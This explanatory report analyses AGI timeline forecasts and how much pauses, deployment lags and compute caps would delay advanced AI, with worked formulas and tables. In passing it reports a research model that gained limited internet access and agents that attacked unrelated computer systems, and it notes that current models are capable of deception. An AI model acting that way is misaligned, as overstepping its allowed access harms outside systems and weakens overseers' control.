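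The August forecast of an Automated Coder shows how such an extrapolation works. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, where uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If today's uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date is about September 2027. If it is 1.2, the top of the range that METR measured in an earlier study, the date is about May 2029. METR thought that study's figures were too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The forecast therefore varies by 20 months depending on the estimate of today's uplift, which researchers could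 in principle settle by measurement.

Raw training compute is no longer the main input to these forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026, though they were very unsure, that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Models had still improved a great deal. Companies now also put compute into reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the experiments behind new methods, so the size of the largest training run is a poor measure of how much compute they use. Lifland and colleagues call it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines capability.

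Compute still matters in their model because experiments need it, and progress slows if the supply of compute grows more slowly. But forecasters can now watch AI automate research directly, so they don't have to guess how many FLOPs that would take. The largest recent surprise came from a change that METR couldn't find in training compute, which is a problem for the simple claim that compute and investment predict when AGI arrives. These indicators don't offer much support for the claim about individuals' intent either, since none of them measures how badly anybody wants AGI. Seeing results inside a company helped, which may also be why its leaders' dates have lately been better than outsiders'.

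### Dates from hardware that forecasters have held for decades

In 1988 Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). That date was too early, and he revised it to the 2020s, the forecast that Gwern later checked against GPT-3. Computing had kept getting cheaper, so the price curve wasn't the main problem with the first date. A forecaster also needs to know how much computing humanlike abilities require.

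The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated computing power, and has said since 1999 that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. Shane Legg has predicted AGI by about 2028 since before DeepMind was well known, and still gives at least even odds of minimal AGI by then. He has said that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil, so the two forecasts are far from independent.

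Unlike Musk, both men have kept their predicted dates fixed, so the time remaining has shrunk by a year every year. For most of that period, nearly all experts thought the dates were absurdly early, but they are now close to what people at the leading companies expect. Neither man knew who would build AGI or how much those people would want it. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, that will be strong support for the claim that compute and investment better predict its timing over the long run.

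If Kurzweil and Legg turn out to be right, luck would be part of the reason. At the rate transistors improved, a tenfold error in the compute needed shifts a forecast by almost five years, and nobody in 1999 knew the requirement even that precisely. We also remember these two forecasters because their dates could still prove right. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected average human intelligence in three to eight years. Neither based his date on the falling price of computing, but Moravec did in 1988, and his forecast also missed.

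### What nobody can score yet

Even when AGI arrives, we will have only one result by which to judge each forecaster. The August forecasts for an Automated Coder that Lifland and colleagues published side by side show how little that one result may settle.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
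| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028, it will fall inside all three ranges. Kokotajlo will get the best score because he spread his probability least, but one event can't show whether he was better informed or just more confident. Accurate forecasts of test scores don't fully solve this problem, because nobody knows how high a system must score on tests with clear answers before it counts as AGI. AI has solved hundreds of open maths problems without a large effect on GDP, a combination few people would have thought possible ten years ago.

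Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. Until August, the AI Futures Project hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for a slowdown, and its authors disagreed about this. It now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the dates easier to interpret, but if companies or governments slow AI down substantially, there will be no way to tell whether the forecast of SAR in 2027 was right.

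## How far leaders can delay advanced AI by choice

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had the money and chips to train or release a more capable model and decided to wait, so these delays test intent more directly than anything in the spending data. Researchers have since modelled how much several such choices, and the stricter ones that critics want, would change when advanced AI arrives.

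### The pauses and delays of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's account, says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. Even if the two pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's research, they would have set the company back by a total of 25 days.

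OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Withholding a model from customers costs revenue but probably does little to delay AGI, since the developer can keep working on the successor. It may also set rivals back slightly, because they can't train on an unreleased model's answers.

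Anthropic's main delay was to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff who had worked on making models more capable are moving to safety projects.

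Anthropic had already held back some finished models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company paused general releases of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and that it limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Anthropic will now also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

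### Why a six-week delay costs two or three days

Using its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project found that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Most of the research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods, and when pretraining starts in January they can use whatever they have learned since November. The forum user annawang (2026), who prefers delays at a later stage, calls this build-up of unused methods an algorithmic overhang in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*.

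Anthropic loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If that model would have made progress 6 percent faster than the current one does, having it 42 days late delays progress by 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the modelled figure is slightly too low. Moving 100 people to other work would also slow progress for as long as they stayed there.

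This result shows that a six-week delay can set back progress towards AGI by less than three days, so an announcement can mislead a forecaster who assumes AGI will be delayed by the same amount. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial effect, since a competitor may release a better model first and the company may lose six weeks of sales or prestige.

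### Waiting before using a new model for research

AI now does much of the research on the next generation of AI, so Anthropic's 14-day wait before using its best model delays each improvement's contribution to the next. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the median delay in Lifland's modelling would be about two weeks for SAR, which would fully automate AI research, and about four weeks for TED-AI, which could automate nearly all office work.

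The delay grows with the milestone because the wait acts again and again. A simplified model shows how. Let *S* be the contribution AI makes to research, and suppose *S* grows at a rate proportional to the contribution of the model that researchers are using. Without a wait, *S* grows exponentially at some rate *r*. With a wait of length *L*, researchers always use a model that is *L* out of date, and the growth rate falls to a value λ that satisfies

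λ = *r* × e^(−λ*L*)

The time needed for *S* to grow by a factor *M* rises from ln(*M*) ÷ *r* to ln(*M*) ÷ λ. When *L* is short compared with the time *S* takes to grow, the difference is about

delay = *L* × ln(*M*)

Each doubling of AI's contribution therefore adds a delay of about 0.7 times the waiting period, or ten days if the wait is 14 days. If the contribution grows 2.7-fold before SAR and another 2.7-fold before TED-AI, the formula gives Lifland's figures of two and four weeks. The AI Futures Project's model is much more complicated, but it includes the same mechanism.

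Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland modelled such a rule and estimates, with high uncertainty, that it would delay SAR by about 2 months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A company that could keep using slightly improved versions without waiting would lose less time.

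*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the AI Futures Project's latest model, in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Both delays are a little longer than Lifland's for TED-AI, as expected for a later milestone. The two analyses agree well, but they use the same model, so if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, both analyses are wrong.

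Gould and Bostock's 14-day rule causes 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, while the 60-day rule causes only 2.1. This ratio also falls with longer waits in the simplified model. A longer wait slows growth, so the AI model researchers are allowed to use is closer to the newest one than it would have been at full speed. Gould and Bostock say research carries on with a model that is only slightly worse.

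The statistician Olle Häggström made a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that six more generations of Claude separate us from the point of no return and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He concluded that the promise was hopelessly inadequate. Since progress doesn't stop during the waits, 84 days is close to an upper limit for six generations, and the modelled delay of 37 days is less than half of it.

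### Limiting the compute for research

Larger delays require taking away an input, such as compute, rather than postponing its use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable, with independent auditors checking the company's records. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for this and 19 percent to serve customers. The cap would move chips to serving customers and safety research, so none would have to sit idle. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid acceleration they expect once AI improves AI) by about a year.

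A simple calculation makes the figure plausible. Cutting research from 64 to 15 percent of the company's compute reduces research compute 4.3-fold. If the company's total compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, as the compute in the largest training runs has done, research compute will return to its old level after roughly a year. A fixed percentage cap therefore slows research most at the start. To keep research compute constant, the government would have to lower the cap every year.

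AI could also make up for part of the cut. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stays the same, cutting compute by a factor of 4.3 slows progress to 52 percent of its previous rate. Labour would have to become 3.3 times as productive to restore that rate. AI might eventually provide that much extra labour, but the chips it would run on are also covered by the cap.

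Tadepalli uses the same formula to question how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration AI caused. METR put AI's share at 80 percent. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and when Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share falls below half. If this is right, compute limits would slow progress more than METR's figures suggest, and forecasters who now watch only automation might underestimate how much progress still depends on compute.

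| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
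| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that a compute cap slows research immediately, while a deployment lag does more over the long term because the feedback from AI gets stronger. They conclude that the best policy, leaving politics aside, would combine the two.

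Amodei is open to limits on compute but prefers to block the training or use of more capable models until their developer has made matching progress on safety. He likes that a company wanting to move faster would have to make its models safer. But this makes the delay much harder to forecast. Someone who knows the size of a compute cap can estimate its effect within a broad range, while the length of a safety-based block depends on how quickly researchers solve the safety problems and how strictly that progress is judged.

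### One company or all of them

A company can delay its own work by as long as it likes, but the first AGI arrives when the fastest developer builds it. If a slowdown covers the current leader, and everyone else carries on as before, then

shift in the arrival date = the smaller of (delay accepted, lead over the fastest developer not covered)

Suppose Anthropic is on course to reach AGI two months before OpenAI, and decides to take six extra months. OpenAI then reaches it first, and AGI arrives two months later than it would have. If OpenAI would have been first anyway, Anthropic's decision doesn't change the arrival date. The modelled delays in the table are therefore delays to a leading developer's own progress. They apply to the arrival date only if its competitors also slow down or are so far behind that the leader still finishes first.

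This is why Amodei won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait alone. Häggström finds that indefensible because he thinks anybody on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. The formula doesn't settle that moral argument, but it implies that with leading companies a few months apart, a unilateral stop would delay advanced AI by a few months at most unless other companies followed.

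Amodei thinks rivals often follow when a company adopts a responsible practice. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He also admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into the race to advance AI as well as the race to the top. It would be hard to show that Anthropic has delayed AGI on balance, even if each of its pauses caused some delay.

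In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Soon afterwards, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government could already impose a slowdown on American companies with hardly any preparation. One of their options would require each company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including developing more capable models. Another would make companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for research, more than three times the longest wait in Amodei's initial range.

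A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, would impose both a compute cap and a deployment lag from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Futures Project, which favors the bill, has advised one of its sponsors. If the bill passes and stays in force, no covered company could gain on the others by ignoring the limits, which is the main thing a voluntary pause can't guarantee.

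### How China limits an American slowdown

If a rule binds every American developer, the fastest developer it doesn't cover is probably Chinese. Amodei estimates that American developers rarely lead by more than six to twelve months. If Chinese progress didn't depend on what American companies do, a two-year American slowdown would delay AGI by a year at most, and China would build it first.

Chinese progress depends on American companies. Lifland and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slower American industry would give Chinese developers less to distil or steal. An American pause could therefore slow China too, so the United States could wait longer than its measured lead in months suggests, though nobody knows how much longer.

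Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. On this view, the United States could give up some months of research and still speed up again later if it had to. The main risks are that export controls fail, or that China pools its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs divided. Even a large lead in chips won't help a government that notices too late that a rival has overtaken it.

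A deal with China would remove the limit on delay, since every fast developer would then be part of the slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) lists global coordination as the third of three steps, after outside evaluators inside each company and coordination among democracies. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips at the same time. The AI Futures Project considers an agreement with China much more urgent than Amodei does, because it thinks a short delay won't be enough.

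### Pacing or pausing

Amodei argues for slowing AI development but not stopping it. He thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose or wait longer for benefits such as cures for diseases. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

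He has changed his mind about slowing down AI, though. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because there was no good way to use the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world, so researchers had little to learn from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are capable of deception and of attacking computer systems, which makes them worth studying. He was persuaded that the time was needed in 2026, when AI began to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

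Gould and Bostock object that his proposals wouldn't achieve that delay of a year or two, whether or not such a delay would be enough. By their figures, his proposed 60-day wait would gain about four months. His other proposal, to block models that lack adequate safeguards, could gain more time, but only if an agency were willing to use that power for a long time.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland and his colleagues there think that learning to build superintelligence safely will probably take many years, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States can't get enough time by slowing down alone. They want the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, American companies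 would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

The two sides disagree most about how hard the safety problem is. If one or two years are enough to solve it, Amodei can hope to get that time from the American lead, perhaps extended a little by export controls. If it takes ten years, the lead is almost irrelevant, and getting enough time depends on an agreement. They also disagree about whether a pause would make China more willing to negotiate or give it a chance to catch up, and there is little evidence either way.

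A long pause might also be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post by wolajacy (2026), argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, and that a pause would break it and leave only the slow improvement of chips. If progress came only from cheaper computing, which improves 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take about 17 years instead of three. That is too slow for a central estimate, because researchers would presumably keep finding better algorithms. Investors also didn't panic when Anthropic announced a six-week delay, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. But six weeks is a very mild test, and shareholders who expected years without a new model might react quite differently.

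### The chance of a long delay

The models in the table estimate how much a given policy would delay AI, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely anyone is to adopt it. Macroscopic Ventures, a funder, asked a panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre how likely deliberate pacing was to delay TED-AI. The panel gave a 19 percent chance of a delay of a year or more, counting both voluntary slowdowns and any that the American government might require (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*).

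Most of the forecasters on the panel thought a one-month delay would be easy to achieve, and some thought existing safety measures had already caused one. Longer delays would need coordination among all the companies near the frontier. The forecasters thought this might require government intervention, and perhaps a catastrophe to prompt it. They judged American states more likely than the federal government to try to slow AI development, but less able to cause a major delay. A federal law would need either the president's support or two-thirds of both houses of Congress.

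Four of the eight forecasters put the chance of a month's delay from government pacing at 25 to 30 percent, and the other four put it at 55 to 70 percent. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17 to 80 percent, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to a deal. Multiplying that range by the 19 percent chance of a one-year delay gives a chance of about 3 to 15 percent for a two-year delay.

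Generalist forecasters have underestimated AI progress recently, but this question is mostly about companies, legislatures and foreign policy, which they have forecast more accurately. Their estimate is therefore probably more reliable than one they might give for when TED-AI will arrive. However, the situation has no close precedent, and the panel had only eight people.

### Adding the delay to a forecast

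The AI Futures Project's dates for TED-AI assume no more pacing than in the recent past, so Oscar could add the panel's delay to them. For each of the project's forecasters, he took the distribution of arrival dates from the August 2026 model runs and adjusted it to match that person's new median and new chance of arrival by the end of 2027, published in November. He then drew a random delay from the panel's pooled forecast, interpolating between the four thresholds, and added it to the arrival date.

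In symbols, let *F*(*t*) be the chance that TED-AI arrives by date *t* without further pacing, and let *D* be the delay. The combined chance is the average of *F* over all possible delays:

P(arrival by *t*) = E[*F*(*t* − *D*)]

The median date moved back by 7 to 9 months, depending on whose forecast he started from. That is closer to the panel's mean delay of about 8 months than to its median of about 4. When the original forecast is spread over several years, *F* is close to a straight line around its median, so the median of the sum moves by roughly the mean delay.

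The mean is twice the median because there is a small chance of a very long delay. An 81 percent chance of a 4-month delay and a 19 percent chance of a 25-month delay would have about the same median and mean as the panel's forecast. In this simplified version, the longer delay contributes almost 5 of the 8 months in the mean. Knowing in advance which delay would happen could remove a standard deviation of about eight months from the forecast, so information about these decisions would be useful even if every technical input were known.

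Oscar assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI would otherwise arrive early or late, but the speed of progress could make pacing either less or more likely. Very fast progress gives governments less time to pass laws, and the panellists who thought government pacing least likely tended to expect AI soonest. But fast progress also frightens people, which could make them act. Oscar expects the lack of time to have the stronger effect.

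If he is right, the average delay might be 4 months in the earlier half of cases and 12 months in the later half. The mean would still be 8 months, but the forecast would be wider because the later dates would move back further than the early ones. The adjustment may then be too large for someone like Kokotajlo, who expects TED-AI early, because it combines his short timeline with a delay estimate that comes partly from panellists who expect governments to have longer to act.

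The sum may also count some delay twice. The AI Futures Project's forecast already includes recent pacing. Some panellists thought a month of delay was already certain, and if they included that month in their answers, Oscar's method adds it again.
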